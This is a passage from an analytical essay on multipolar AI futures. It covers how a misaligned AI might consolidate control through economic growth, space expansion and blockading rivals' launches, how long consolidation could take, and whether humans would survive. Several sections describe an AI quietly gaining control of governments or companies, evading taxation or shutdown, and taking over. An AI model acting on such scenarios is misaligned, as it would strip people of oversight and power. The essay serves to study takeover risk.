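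An AI would also escape some of the pressures that Davidson expects to spread a country's technology. He thinks many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies, and that American companies would compete to sell abroad. A misaligned AI might not object to that, and if its copies shared its goals, they wouldn't undercut each other or break away once they had won. An alliance of AIs with different goals would still face the problem of the 51 and the 49, unless its members merged.

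But a misaligned AI may own nothing at the start, so it would be more like Davidson's company than like a country. It would have to acquire physical capital while governments could still tax it, seize its property or cut off its power. Until it had its own factories, it would need to trade, and its customers could learn from what it sold. It could avoid much of this difficulty by quietly gaining control of the leading country's government or companies. People might then restrict exports and build robot factories to stay ahead of a foreign rival, without realising that they were also helping the AI.

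Even an enormous economy might not be enough to control the others. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either country, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson acknowledged that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disable its rivals' weapons eventually. The threat of retaliation might deter an AI less than it deters a government if the AI could keep copies of itself somewhere safe, but the AI would still need enough surviving power plants and factories to rebuild.

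## Whether the first AI in space can shut the others out

A leading economy confined to Earth eventually reaches physical limits, and its rivals can then catch up. Expanding into space might let it stay ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches Earth. Davidson argues in an essay for Forethought that capturing all of it could raise economic output about a billionfold, provided raw materials didn't run short. Whoever captured most of that energy would have a far larger economy than any on Earth.

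### Proportional shares and exclusion

Davidson considers two ways in which rivals might divide the solar system. In the first, each takes resources in proportion to the power it already has. A country with 60 percent of world output gets 60 percent of the sunlight, so expansion doesn't change its share. But dividing resources this way can make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a leader owns a quarter of the Earth's resources but uses them 27 times as productively as everyone else, which gives it 90 percent of world output. Once the others learn its methods, its share falls to 25 percent. If it had claimed 90 percent of the Sun's energy while it was ahead, the others would have only a ninth as much energy as the leader, even after matching its technology.

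In the second case, the first mover gets more than a proportional share, and a country with 60 percent of output ends up with over 90 percent of the solar system. That requires the leader to grow sixfold relative to its rivals. Davidson thought this plausible but didn't try to settle the question. *How to make the future better* applies the argument to single companies as well as countries, and adds that the winner might not need military action.

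The competition among AIs might also be decided before any of them expands into space. A reader commenting on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guessed that economies could grow so much on Earth that one would gain a decisive strategic advantage before leaving.

### How a head start becomes most of the sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how quickly an automated industry could surround the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors in orbit. The industry would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines would use the power to mine the planet, launch the material into space and turn half of it into thin mirrors, which would beam energy back for more mining. Even if each batch took five years to process and put into position, the machines would use up Mercury in about 31 years, and most of its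 mass would leave in the last four.

By the delay formula that Binder used for factories, these assumptions imply that power doubles roughly every eight months. If two rivals' collectors double equally fast and the leader starts h doublings earlier, then when the sunlight runs out

ratio of their shares = starting ratio × 2^h

| Leader's head start | Final share if it starts with 60% of capacity | If it starts with 25% |
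|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 25% |
| 8 months (1 doubling) | 75% | 40% |
| 16 months (2 doublings) | 86% | 57% |
| 32 months (4 doublings) | 96% | 84% |
| 4 years (6 doublings) | 99% | 96% |

A leader with 60 percent of capacity would therefore reach 90 percent with a head start of about 21 months, without attacking anyone. With faster industry, a shorter head start would be enough. A latecomer would still find plenty of metal, because the swarm needs less than 0.1 percent of the planets' total mass. But collectors close to the Sun would shade everything further out, including the Earth.

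Nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself, even on Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg considered the technology plausible within the next few millennia, though superintelligent AI could bring it much sooner. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimated that the start of a Dyson swarm was probably only 10 to 35 years away.

### Launch capacity in 2026

Until industry in space can supply itself, everything it needs has to come up by rocket. The investment firm a16z counted 14 organisations that launched more than one orbital-class rocket in 2025, of which four were American, six Chinese and four from elsewhere. The field is less even than these numbers make it look. In *New PPI Report Warns that the U.S. Rocket Launch Market*, Guenther (2025) cites a count in which SpaceX made more than 95 percent of American launches in 2024.

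The gap could soon widen. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson, 2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space* explains that orbital data centres depend on Starship cutting launch costs to about $100 a kilogram or less.

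If each side's industry in space started in proportion to the mass it could launch, a side with 99 percent of launch capacity would start six or seven doublings ahead of a rival with the rest, or more than four years ahead at the pace of the Mercury project. But the leading side might lose its advantage in launch capacity before it could use it. RAND's Abramson, Blanc and colleagues (2026) warn in *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* that the American military advantage in space has been eroding as China invests more.

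An AI could gain access to space without owning a rocket company, through a company or government that trusted it. The concentration of launch capacity would help it, since it would have to win over only one supplier.

### Stopping rivals' rockets

To exclude its rivals completely, a leader would have to stop them from reaching orbit, or "pull up the ladder", in the Forethought podcast's phrase. It could use space-based interceptors, which are weapons in orbit that hit rockets soon after launch. The United States plans to build them for Golden Dome, its missile-defence system.

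Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so at any moment most are out of reach of a given launch site. If one in 50 is close enough, the leader needs 50 in orbit for each rocket it wants to stop, and a rival that launched 20 at once could get some through unless the leader had at least 1,000. Cheap launch makes that many interceptors affordable, but the rival only needs to get one rocket through if a single rocket can carry a self-copying factory. The leader would then have to find and destroy the factory before it spread.

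Rivals could fight back by jamming or hacking the interceptors, blinding them with ground-based lasers, or striking the leader's launch sites. A speaker in CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* said that nearly every country in a survey of such weapons has some form of electronic warfare, while far fewer have the kinds more likely to escalate a conflict. A losing rival could also fill low orbit with debris. That wouldn't get its own rockets through, but it might delay the leader until the two were more evenly matched.

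Military writers disagree about whether attackers have the advantage in orbit. Goodman's *Offensive Dominance in Space* argues that better weapons, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking favour the attacker. Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine is making space a defensive domain* finds that the balance is shifting towards defence, because constellations now contain thousands of satellites. Both could be right about different targets. A communications network can lose 50 of its 5,000 satellites and keep working, but a rival's first factory in space would be a single target and hard to replace.

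The leader might also be reluctant to use such a system. Shooting down another nuclear power's rockets could start a war on Earth, particularly if the same interceptors could stop that country's missiles and leave it unable to retaliate. In the podcast, Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it. A misaligned AI might be less cautious if it had less to lose on Earth.

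### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 declares that space and the bodies in it are "not subject to national appropriation" by claims of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. It also leaves every state free to explore and use space. A country that closed orbit to its rivals would break the treaty.

The Outer Space Treaty deals less clearly with a country that uses far more of the resources in space than anyone else. It sets no limit on how much sunlight a state may collect, and since 2015 American law has let companies own the resources they extract in space. Any member can also leave the treaty with a year's notice.

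Governments would struggle to close these gaps. The Space Review notes that changing the formal rules takes agreement among sovereign states, and that China and Russia have declined to sign the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles promoted by the United States. The two countries are building a separate framework for the Moon. In the meantime, whoever arrives first may shape the rules in practice. The Belfer Center expects those who arrive early, at the Moon's south pole for instance, to gain influence over later access and use of resources.

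### Whether rivals would attack first

Rivals that foresaw the swarm would have good reason to act early. At the pace of the Mercury project, the swarm would collect as much sunlight as falls on the whole Earth about 20 years before it was complete. It would still cover only a billionth of the sky around the Sun, but its owner might already be too strong to stop, so a balancing coalition would have to form well before then.

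This period looks dangerous under Powell's argument about shifts in power, because war would destroy so little of what the rivals were competing for. A war on Earth might ruin half the world's industry, but almost all the energy is sunlight in space, which would be untouched. If war destroyed only 1 percent of the total at stake, an expected shift in power of just over one percentage point would be enough to prevent a deal, and expansion could shift power by far more than that. The calculation changes if a war might destroy both sides or leave neither able to reach space, because they would then risk losing the sunlight too.

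The Sun also produces so much energy that some rivals would be easy to satisfy. One percent of its output is at least 10 million times what the Earth receives. A government that mainly wanted security and prosperity for its citizens might be content with that, and the leader would give up very little. Davidson suggests that a leader could also credibly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty. But an AI that valued every additional unit of energy equally would demand a share closer to its chance of winning a war.

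Either kind of rival would need more than a promise from the leader, since the leader could break it later. The rival could ask for its own collectors and factories in space, and the means to defend them, before the leader became too strong. The Forethought podcast discusses how the prospect of a space race could shape a bargain between the United States and China even if the race never happened.

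### Six hours of the Sun's energy

A leader that controlled the solar system would still have only one of the hundreds of billions of stars in the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know why no aliens have reached us, so they calculated what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that copies itself from local material and builds whatever else it needs. They assumed a replicator would weigh 30 grams, with 500 tons as a conservative upper limit.

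A launcher such as a giant electromagnetic gun would accelerate the probes, so they would need to carry only enough fuel to slow down. Because dust could destroy some on the way, two of the slower probes or 40 of the fastest would go to each galaxy. The last two columns show how long a Dyson swarm's entire output would be needed to power the launches.

| Rocket for slowing down | Launch mass with 30-gram replicator | Speed | Galaxies within reach | Time for 30-gram replicators | Time for 500-ton replicators |
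|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tons | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tons | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg think the assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency are the weakest part of the design. If there were ten times as many large dust particles, getting beyond the nearest galaxies would be difficult.

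If the small replicators work, owning most of the sunlight wouldn't keep rivals from reaching the rest of the universe. A rival with 1 percent of the swarm could power all the fusion launches in 25 days. Two fusion probes for a single galaxy would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in six years. The leader would have to stop its rivals from launching, or reach the other galaxies first.

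### Getting there first

Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group might send "police probes" throughout the universe to stop anyone from escaping its control, even if it had no other use for the territory. Several civilisations that would all prefer an empty universe could race to settle it because each feared that another might take it first.

The speed of the leader's probes determines how long it would have to guard against escape. Suppose its police probes travel at 80 percent of light speed to a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away, about the distance to Andromeda. They arrive after 3.1 million years. A rival's probe at 99 percent of light speed takes 2.5 million years, so it could leave almost 600,000 years later and get there first. If the leader's probes also travelled at 99 percent, a rival that left more than 26,000 years later couldn't arrive first even at the speed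 of light.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled what happens when nobody can enforce such control. Colonists land at a star, grow there, and send out "seeds" to settle others. The first to arrive at a star keeps it. If the colonists spend a time s growing, take a time δ to stop at the next star, and their seeds travel a distance x at speed v, their lineage advances at an average speed of

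x / (s + δ + x/v)

If seeds travel 10 light-years between stars at half the speed of light, colonists who spend 20 years at each star advance at a quarter of light speed, ignoring the time needed to stop. Those who spend five years at each star advance at two fifths of light speed. They reach new stars first, as long as they can still launch enough seeds for at least one to survive on average. After many generations, the colonists who sustain the highest speed hold the frontier, and they have little left over for any other purpose. AIs that entered this race with different goals might all end up behaving alike at the frontier.

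Armstrong and Sandberg reply that the selection Hanson describes needs many short hops. Their probes go straight to distant galaxies, so only two or three generations separate the first launch from the last colony, and competition has little time to change anyone's behaviour. *Space races* notes that this long-range design was not optimised for speed, so competition within a civilisation might still lead that civilisation to use more resources.

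A single power that formed before expansion could prevent the race. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that the colonists' behaviour depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Several AIs could also prevent the race by agreeing on shares before any launched, provided they could enforce the agreement while the probes were still within reach.

### Why distance favours the defender

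Once a distant colony is well established, conquering it may be nearly impossible. Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two civilisations that each control a galaxy. The attacker has three main weapons.

An AI that controlled a galaxy could combine the energy of its stars into lasers powerful enough to destroy the Earth in about a thousandth of a second. A target in another galaxy would get no warning. But if the galaxies were 2.5 million light-years apart, the attacker would have to aim using light that left the target five million years before the beam arrived. It could predict the positions of stars and planets over that time well enough to hit them, but not those of billions of small habitats that kept changing course.

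Projectiles travelling near the speed of light could steer towards moving targets. But at 90 percent of light speed, they would give the defender up to 250,000 years of warning. The defender would only have to push them slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching them from so far away. An invasion fleet would fare even worse, because it would have to slow down in full view of a defender with a whole galaxy's industry nearby.

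Millidge's argument applies to a defender that has prepared and spread out, not to a civilisation on one planet or around one star. Within the solar system, light takes hours at most to travel between planets, so an attacker could see where its targets are and respond quickly. One AI might therefore dominate the solar system but be unable to recover a galaxy that a rival had already settled.

To keep the universe to itself while its rivals survived, the leader would have to block their probes until its own had secured the places they might go. That could take thousands of years for nearby stars and millions for other galaxies. The blockade would have to be extremely reliable. If the chance of a probe getting through were 1 in 10,000 each year, the blockade would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 100,000. A leader planning that far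 ahead might find it easier to disarm or destroy its rivals, or to absorb them through a merger.

### An AI's own distant copies

Distance could also divide an AI that had no rivals left. Suppose it sends a copy of itself to Andromeda. A message takes 2.5 million years to get there, and the reply takes as long to return. If the copy's goals change, the original will learn of it too late to prevent it, and the copy will have all the defender's advantages against any attempt to regain control of it. The expansion of the universe will eventually cut off all contact with the most distant colonies.

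An AI that foresaw this could lock its copies' goals before they left. Armstrong and Sandberg think that a civilisation could keep its colonies' motives the same, since so few generations separate them, and that a single decision-maker could give probes programming that never changes. But the copies might then be unable to correct a mistake in their goals, and if they were left free to change them, they might become rivals. An AI that couldn't solve this problem might prefer to leave distant galaxies empty, unless it feared that somebody else would take them.

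If the copies kept the same goals, the result would look much like rule by one AI, even though no central authority could give orders across the distances between them. The copies could still form one singleton by Bostrom's definition if their shared goals were enough to coordinate them. If their goals diverged, each galaxy could have its own singleton.

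## How long consolidation would take

Even an AI that was certain to outgrow its rivals might need anywhere from a few years to several decades to take control. The longer this takes, the more time rivals have to copy the leader, combine against it or negotiate.

### From 60:40 to 99:1

Suppose two AIs hold 60 and 40 percent of all resources, so the leader is 1.5 times as large as its rival. To hold 99 percent it has to be 99 times as large, which means growing 66 times as much as the rival does. If both grow exponentially and the leader's continuous growth rate is higher by d, the number of years this takes is

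t = ln(66) / d

Consolidation would take about 42 years if the leader grew 10 percentage points a year faster than its rivals, and 4.2 years if it grew 100 points faster. Only the gap between the growth rates matters, so a leader growing at 15 percent against rivals at 5 percent would take as long as one growing at 110 percent against rivals at 100 percent.

A leader can also pull away without being more efficient, if growth speeds up with size. On the hyperbolic path that Forethought uses for national economies, the percentage growth rate is proportional to size. If the leader starts at 30 percent a year, its rival starts at 20, and after t years

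leader ÷ rival = 1.5·(1 − 0.2t) / (1 − 0.3t)

| How the rivals grow | Years until leader has 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially, leader 10 points faster | 6.9 | 17.9 | 41.9 |
| Exponentially, leader 100 points faster | 0.7 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Both on the same hyperbolic path | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Exponentially, at the same rate | Never | Never | Never |

On the hyperbolic path, the leader's share rises from 90 to 99 percent in the last ten weeks. By then the leader has grown 196-fold, while the follower has only tripled.

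### Where growth would stop

The 3.3-year figure assumes that nothing slows or stops the leader before it has grown 196-fold, and by the end it would be doubling every four days. Binder's model of an automated economy suggests that growth this fast is very unlikely, because machines take months to build and install.

Suppose instead that neither AI can grow beyond 20 times the leader's starting size. The leader reaches this ceiling after 3.2 years, when it has 92 percent of the total. But the follower is on the same path and reaches the ceiling 20 months later, making the two equal. The leader keeps its advantage only if the limit comes from a shared resource, such as sunlight, and the leader has already taken most of it.

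A limit on how fast the economies can grow would instead cap the leader's share. If neither economy can double faster than once a year, the follower's 20-month lag eventually amounts to 1.7 doublings, and the leader's share settles at 76 percent. If the fastest possible doubling takes four months, it settles at 97 percent. The leader reaches 99 percent only if doubling times can fall to about three months.

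Slower initial growth makes it easier for the leader to reach 99 percent, because it puts the follower further behind in time. A leader that began at 3 percent a year instead of 30 would take 33 years to get there on the hyperbolic path, but a doubling time of two and a half years would be fast enough.

### How copying and coalitions change the figures

If the follower copies enough to cut the gap in growth rates from 10 points to 5, the time doubles from 42 years to 84. If it matches the leader's rate, the split stays the same.

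A follower that is further behind usually has more to copy. Suppose copying closes a fixed percentage of the gap each year, with the gap measured as the number of doublings the follower needs to match the leader. If copying closes 1 percent a year, the leader takes 57 years to reach 99 percent instead of 42. At 2 percent it takes 121 years, and above about 2.2 percent it never gets there. When the leader grows 100 points faster, copying has to close about 22 percent of the gap each year to keep it below 99 percent. On the hyperbolic path, a follower that learned enough to grow at the leader's percentage rate would keep its 40 percent share however fast both grew.

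A coalition would delay the leader little if its members only pooled their economies. If four equal rivals hold the other 40 percent, pooling changes nothing under exponential growth at fixed rates. On the hyperbolic path, it delays the leader by nine days, because the four are a minority either way. To gain more time, they would have to slow or damage the leader through an embargo, sabotage or war.

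An attack that destroyed half of the leader's resources would set it back seven years if it was growing 10 percentage points faster than its rivals, but only eight months if it was growing 100 points faster. A coalition that could repeat the attack at those intervals would keep the leader from ever pulling away. On the hyperbolic path, losing half its resources in the first 20 months would put the leader behind the coalition, but the same loss after three years would only delay its reaching 99 percent by about four months.

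### Extrapolating from 5,000 years of states

The precedent in human history is much slower. Bostrom cited a trend towards larger political units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and regional alliances. He thought this trend pointed to a singleton but gave no date.

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated in a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, that the world had about half a million independent political units in 1500 BC, most of them single villages, and 193 in 2005. He called the trend almost irresistible. In an interview published with the lecture, he said that a world state would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands". In 1978 he had projected that the number would fall to one around 2300, which would require the decline to speed up. If the number kept falling at the average percentage rate implied by his 2005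 figures, it would reach one around 4350.

A simple count of states gives Monaco the same weight as China, so Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, used an "effective number" that gives large states more weight. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each state's share of land or population, the same measure of concentration as for AI developers' computing power. By land, Taagepera estimated that the effective number fell over 5,000 years from close to a million to 24 in 1995. By population, it fell from about a thousand to 15. An exponential curve fitted to the land figures reaches one around the year 3800, and the population curve does so around 4300. Taagepera also reports two earlier projections, by Raoul Naroll and Louis Marano.

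| Projection | What it extends | Date of a single world state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Sizes of historical empires | Even odds by 2200 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of independent units | About 2300 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | 3500 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number by land and by population | 3800 and 4300; about 4000 combined |

*How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024), the most recent projection, gives the year 3700 based on land and 5000 based on population. Adding the sizes of the largest states brings the combined date to 4600. Across all the forecasts, the earliest and latest dates are 2,800 years apart, although the forecasters all extrapolated from much the same history.

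Taagepera's land curve explains 90 percent of the variation but leaves the date of a world state very uncertain. Individual periods differ from the curve by up to a factor of ten, and the trend takes about 1,200 years to change by that much. For this reason, Taagepera thought even a brief world state highly unlikely before about 2600.

Long reversals are also common. The effective number by land fell to nine in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, and rose back to 24 by 1995. At the trend's rate, undoing that rise would take about 500 years. By population, the number has shown no lasting decline since about AD 100. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* describes a cycle in which large powers rise and fall, within a longer trend towards bigger ones. Forecasters can easily mistake a temporary peak in state size for a permanent minimum. Naroll assumed in his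 forecast that there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up 24 years later.

Empires may also no longer be able to grow the way they used to. Many set size records by taking over deserts, steppe or tundra where few people lived. Taagepera pointed out that states have now divided up almost all such land, so any new record has to come at another state's expense. Expanding into space could remove that obstacle, at least for whoever got there first.

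Decolonisation accounts for part of the recent rise in the number of states, and *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* treats it as masking the general trend towards larger powers. Graber (2015) considers whether consolidation continued in a new form in the twentieth century, as countries gave up a little autonomy to join the League of Nations and then the United Nations, and finds that membership of such bodies rose closely in line with population density. But the analysis has only 11 data points, and two quantities that both rise over a century will tend to correlate whether or not one causes the other.

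### Wendt's case for an inevitable world state

A trend can stop, so extrapolation can't show that a world state has to come. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt tried to give a reason why it must. He defined a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence.

Wendt argues that two pressures push states towards a world state. People and groups will fight for recognition, meaning that others accept them as having standing and rights. Meanwhile, states with no authority above them compete to develop better weapons, which makes these fights more and more destructive. At first, states accept no limits on what they may do to each other. Strong states conquer weak ones, while equals wear each other out until they agree to recognise each other's sovereignty. Limited wars continue, but citizens see less reason to die in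 them and press their governments to settle disputes peacefully. Wendt expects the process to continue through a world society and a system of collective security until only a world state is stable.

Wendt thought conquest could be a shortcut to a world state, but that it would fail unless the conqueror recognised the conquered people as full members. Otherwise they would eventually try to break away. He allowed for long setbacks and guessed that a world state would emerge in 100 to 200 years, though his argument doesn't depend on the figure. Another version of the article gives "within 100 years". He repeated the longer guess twelve years later in a talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015).

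In the talk, Wendt said that anyone who doubts a world state has to explain why consolidation would stop, perhaps with two states balancing each other forever, which he found implausible. But research on balancing and deterrence offers several reasons why it might stop there. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected to the claim that a world state is inevitable, arguing that very little in politics apart from death is beyond human choice.

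Neither of Wendt's pressures clearly applies to AIs. An AI might care only about resources, not about recognition, and a conquered AI can be deleted, which leaves nobody to rebel. War between AIs might also become less destructive if software attacks left the loser's factories intact. Wendt's argument would then apply mainly to the people living under the AIs, whose resistance might be too weak to matter.

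### Why AIs might not keep to human rates

Going from a 60:40 split to 99:1 lowers the effective number of rivals from 1.92 to 1.02. At the pace of Taagepera's land curve, that drop takes about 330 years. If AIs made everything happen 10 to 100 times faster, the range Kokotajlo considered, it would take about 3 to 33 years.

However, there is no strong reason to expect such a uniform speed-up. Taagepera linked sudden jumps in the size of empires to better ways of governing at a distance, such as Persia's relay stations and, much later, the telegraph. AIs could communicate almost instantly and send copies of themselves to govern, so distance on Earth would hardly limit them. Light cavalry took 400 years to spread from the Middle East to China, while a stolen model could be sent that far in minutes. Faster copying would help followers as well as leaders. Building factories and power plants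 might speed up much less than research.

Taagepera found that large states typically stayed above half their peak size for about 130 years, a figure that hadn't changed in 5,000 years. States that expanded faster also tended to shrink sooner. This history might be a poor guide to how long a winning AI would last, since an AI that ruled through loyal copies of itself could avoid rebellions and succession disputes.

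### Four different end points

Some forecasts seem to conflict because they concern different events. An AI might gain a lasting lead, a majority of resources, the ability to dominate its rivals, or control over them. In the 60:40 example, the leader has a majority from the start. If both AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, it also has a lasting lead, but it may never become able to dominate or control its rival.

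The more decisive fighting is, the sooner a faster-growing AI would be able to dominate its rival. Suppose an AI is able to dominate once it has a 99 percent chance of winning a war, and it grows 10 percentage points a year faster than its rival. Under the ratio formula for conflict, it would reach that point in about 7 years if the decisiveness parameter is 4, 19 years if it is 2, 42 years if it is 1 and 88 years if it is 0.5. A surprise attack that disabled every rival at once could give a smaller AI the same ability much sooner.

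Writers on AI have mostly described what would end a period of rivalry and have seldom estimated how long it would last. Davidson's nine months is the time a company might have in which to acquire most of the world's physical capital. Kokotajlo's 0.3 to 3 years is the lead an AI would need to dominate, which gives little indication of how long it would take to build that lead. *AI 2027* follows events through to actual control, which the merged AI has by 2030, but it is one scenario and doesn't present that interval as an estimate for multipolar worlds in general.

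Wendt's world state needs authority only over the use of force, and countries could keep their own armies, taxes and schools. Bostrom's singleton must also control taxation. A United Nations that could enforce its decisions about war but had no power over taxes might therefore be a world state without being a singleton.

Gaining control over rivals can take a long time, or fail, even for a power strong enough to dominate them. Carneiro said of the Iraq War that overwhelming a country is quite different from pacifying it. He described the same problem in Coosa, a large chiefdom in what is now Georgia. Its paramount chief had left the chiefs he defeated in charge of their own people, and in 1560 one of them stopped paying tribute and broke away. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia half a century later, replaced such chiefs with his brothers and sons. An AI could do something similar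 by running a copy of itself on every computer it captured. If the copies stayed loyal, it might gain control within days wherever machines did the work. Where it still depended on people, it would face the same difficulties as Coosa's paramount chief.

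## Whether people would survive the interval

Whether consolidation takes four years or forty, people might keep power throughout, meaning that they could still change what governments, companies and AIs do. They might lose that power but go on living, perhaps in comfort. Or they might die. Losing power could lead to death, because people would be less able to prevent whatever might kill them later.

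*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two degrees of lost power. In the milder case, people stay rich, and may become richer, while AIs make more and more of the decisions. The paper compares this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the countries around them. In the more severe case, people struggle to get basic necessities even though the economy as a whole is wealthy.

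Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, doubts that people could live for long without some economic or political power over machines. He thinks they must keep such power to avoid extinction, almost by definition.

### War between AIs

People could die in a war started by mistake. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons. Each sets its system to annihilate the other country if it appears to attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, human officers make the final decision, but they act on false information from the faulty system and everyone still dies.

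Such a mistake becomes more likely as the number of rivals grows. Suppose each rival has a separate system for monitoring every other rival, and each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of starting a war by accident. With two rivals there are two systems, and the chance of war within 4.2 years is under 1 percent. With ten rivals there are 90 systems, and the chance rises to about 32 percent. Better sensors or a shared warning system could lower these figures, and not every war would cause extinction.

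Critch also describes a slow war, in which each side reluctantly builds more and more robots to kill the other's citizens and leaders until nobody is left. He thinks a fast war might be more likely to end in extinction, because a slow one gives peacemakers more chances to intervene.

Even Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who prefer rivalry to a single winner, accept that people could become a "civilian casualty" of a long, indecisive war. AIs would have reason to attack each other's power plants and factories, which people also depend on. An AI that didn't need food or clean air might also accept damage that no human government would.

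### What competition does to an AI that helps people

Rivalry could also harm people without any fighting. Kulveit and colleagues, like Ball, argue that people's influence depends on being needed, and they apply this to economies and cultures as well as governments. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending and workers receive about 60 percent of income. Even a dictator needs human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. States funded by oil revenue instead of taxes depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and AI could put every state in a similar position.

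No AI has to seek power for this to happen. A company that has people check every decision will be slower than one that doesn't, and may lose its customers. Governments face the same pressure from military rivals. Early signs could be misleading. In one simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete.

Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes. The security of the payments would therefore depend on how much political influence people still had. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopted them could fall behind those that didn't.

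How heavily competition penalises an AI for helping people depends on what the help costs. Suppose two AIs are the same size and reinvest whatever they don't spend on people. If one always spends a fraction f of its output on people, then

its size relative to its rival = 2^(−f·n)

where n is the number of times the rival has doubled. An AI that spends a tenth of its output on people is half its rival's size after ten doublings, and a quarter after twenty. But if it spends a fixed amount, equal to a tenth of its output at the start, it never falls below nine tenths of its rival's size.

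Feeding eight billion people takes a roughly fixed amount of resources, while asking them to approve decisions takes a roughly constant fraction of the economy, because a larger economy has more decisions to approve. Competition may therefore take away people's power long before keeping them alive takes too many resources. But even a small handicap could matter in a war. At a decisiveness parameter of 4, an AI nine tenths the size of its rival wins only about 40 percent of the time.

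### Industry that needs the same land and air

Critch's best-known story is about companies that trade with each other until they no longer need people. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those without it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to supply one another, forming what he calls a "production web". Within a few years, machines replace nearly all their workers, who retire on generous terms. Goods are cheap, so courts and regulators find it hard to show that anyone has been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, the factories are too well defended to shut down. The companies then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, until people can no longer survive.

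The order of events in the story hardly matters. Engineers could lose their jobs before managers, or banks could automate instead of being bypassed, and competition would still favour whoever produced faster. Critch therefore thinks correcting one AI or company may not be enough, because another could take its place.

Critch also tells a much faster version. Automated trading organisations have deals with almost every major company by day 150, and in the second year they begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Three of the organisations avoid a war by dividing up the planet, but people die anyway. Critch takes no position on whether events could move that fast.

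Waste heat gives a rough idea of how much energy use could grow on Earth. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, or 1/6,000 of the sunlight the planet absorbs. After ten doublings, energy use would equal about a sixth of that sunlight. If the energy came from nuclear power or from space, the waste heat alone would warm the Earth by roughly 10°C. Ten doublings would take ten years if energy use doubled annually, and just over three if it doubled every four months. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat but cover a lot of land.

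The production web is less convincing if the companies' AIs do what their owners want. An obedient automated company could make all the same trades and still spend its profits on protecting farms and rivers. Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, answers that some owners wouldn't object to human extinction. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he estimated that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, would accept extinction for the sake of other goals. His estimate is informal, but a few such owners could matter a great deal if competition rewarded them.

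In the same essay, Critch gave a 35 percent chance that people would go extinct after losing control of one of the first AGIs. He gave a further 50 percent chance that they would survive that stage but gradually hand over the economy to AGIs and die out as a result. By these figures, people who survived the first stage would still face a 77 percent chance of extinction. He expected the handover to happen mostly in the 2030s and the last deaths to follow in the 2040s, so people might live for about a decade after losing power. These figures are one person's judgements and don't come from a model. Kulveit and colleagues cite them but give no dates of their own.

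### Whether people would resist

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens it but none that slows it down. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour can bankrupt a healthy bank if enough customers withdraw their money, and people who expect AIs to take over might likewise organise against them years in advance. Countries could also adopt AI at very different speeds, and some might reverse course.

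The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but mostly to explain why it could fail. AI surveillance could detect protests before they grew, and robot police wouldn't refuse orders. In one version of Critch's story, governments find they can't close the production web without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Strikes, boycotts and votes have the most force while the economy still needs workers and customers, so resistance would have to come early. But resistance could also do harm. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI might cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives, and a divided country might be easier for an AI to manipulate.

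### How rivalry could protect people

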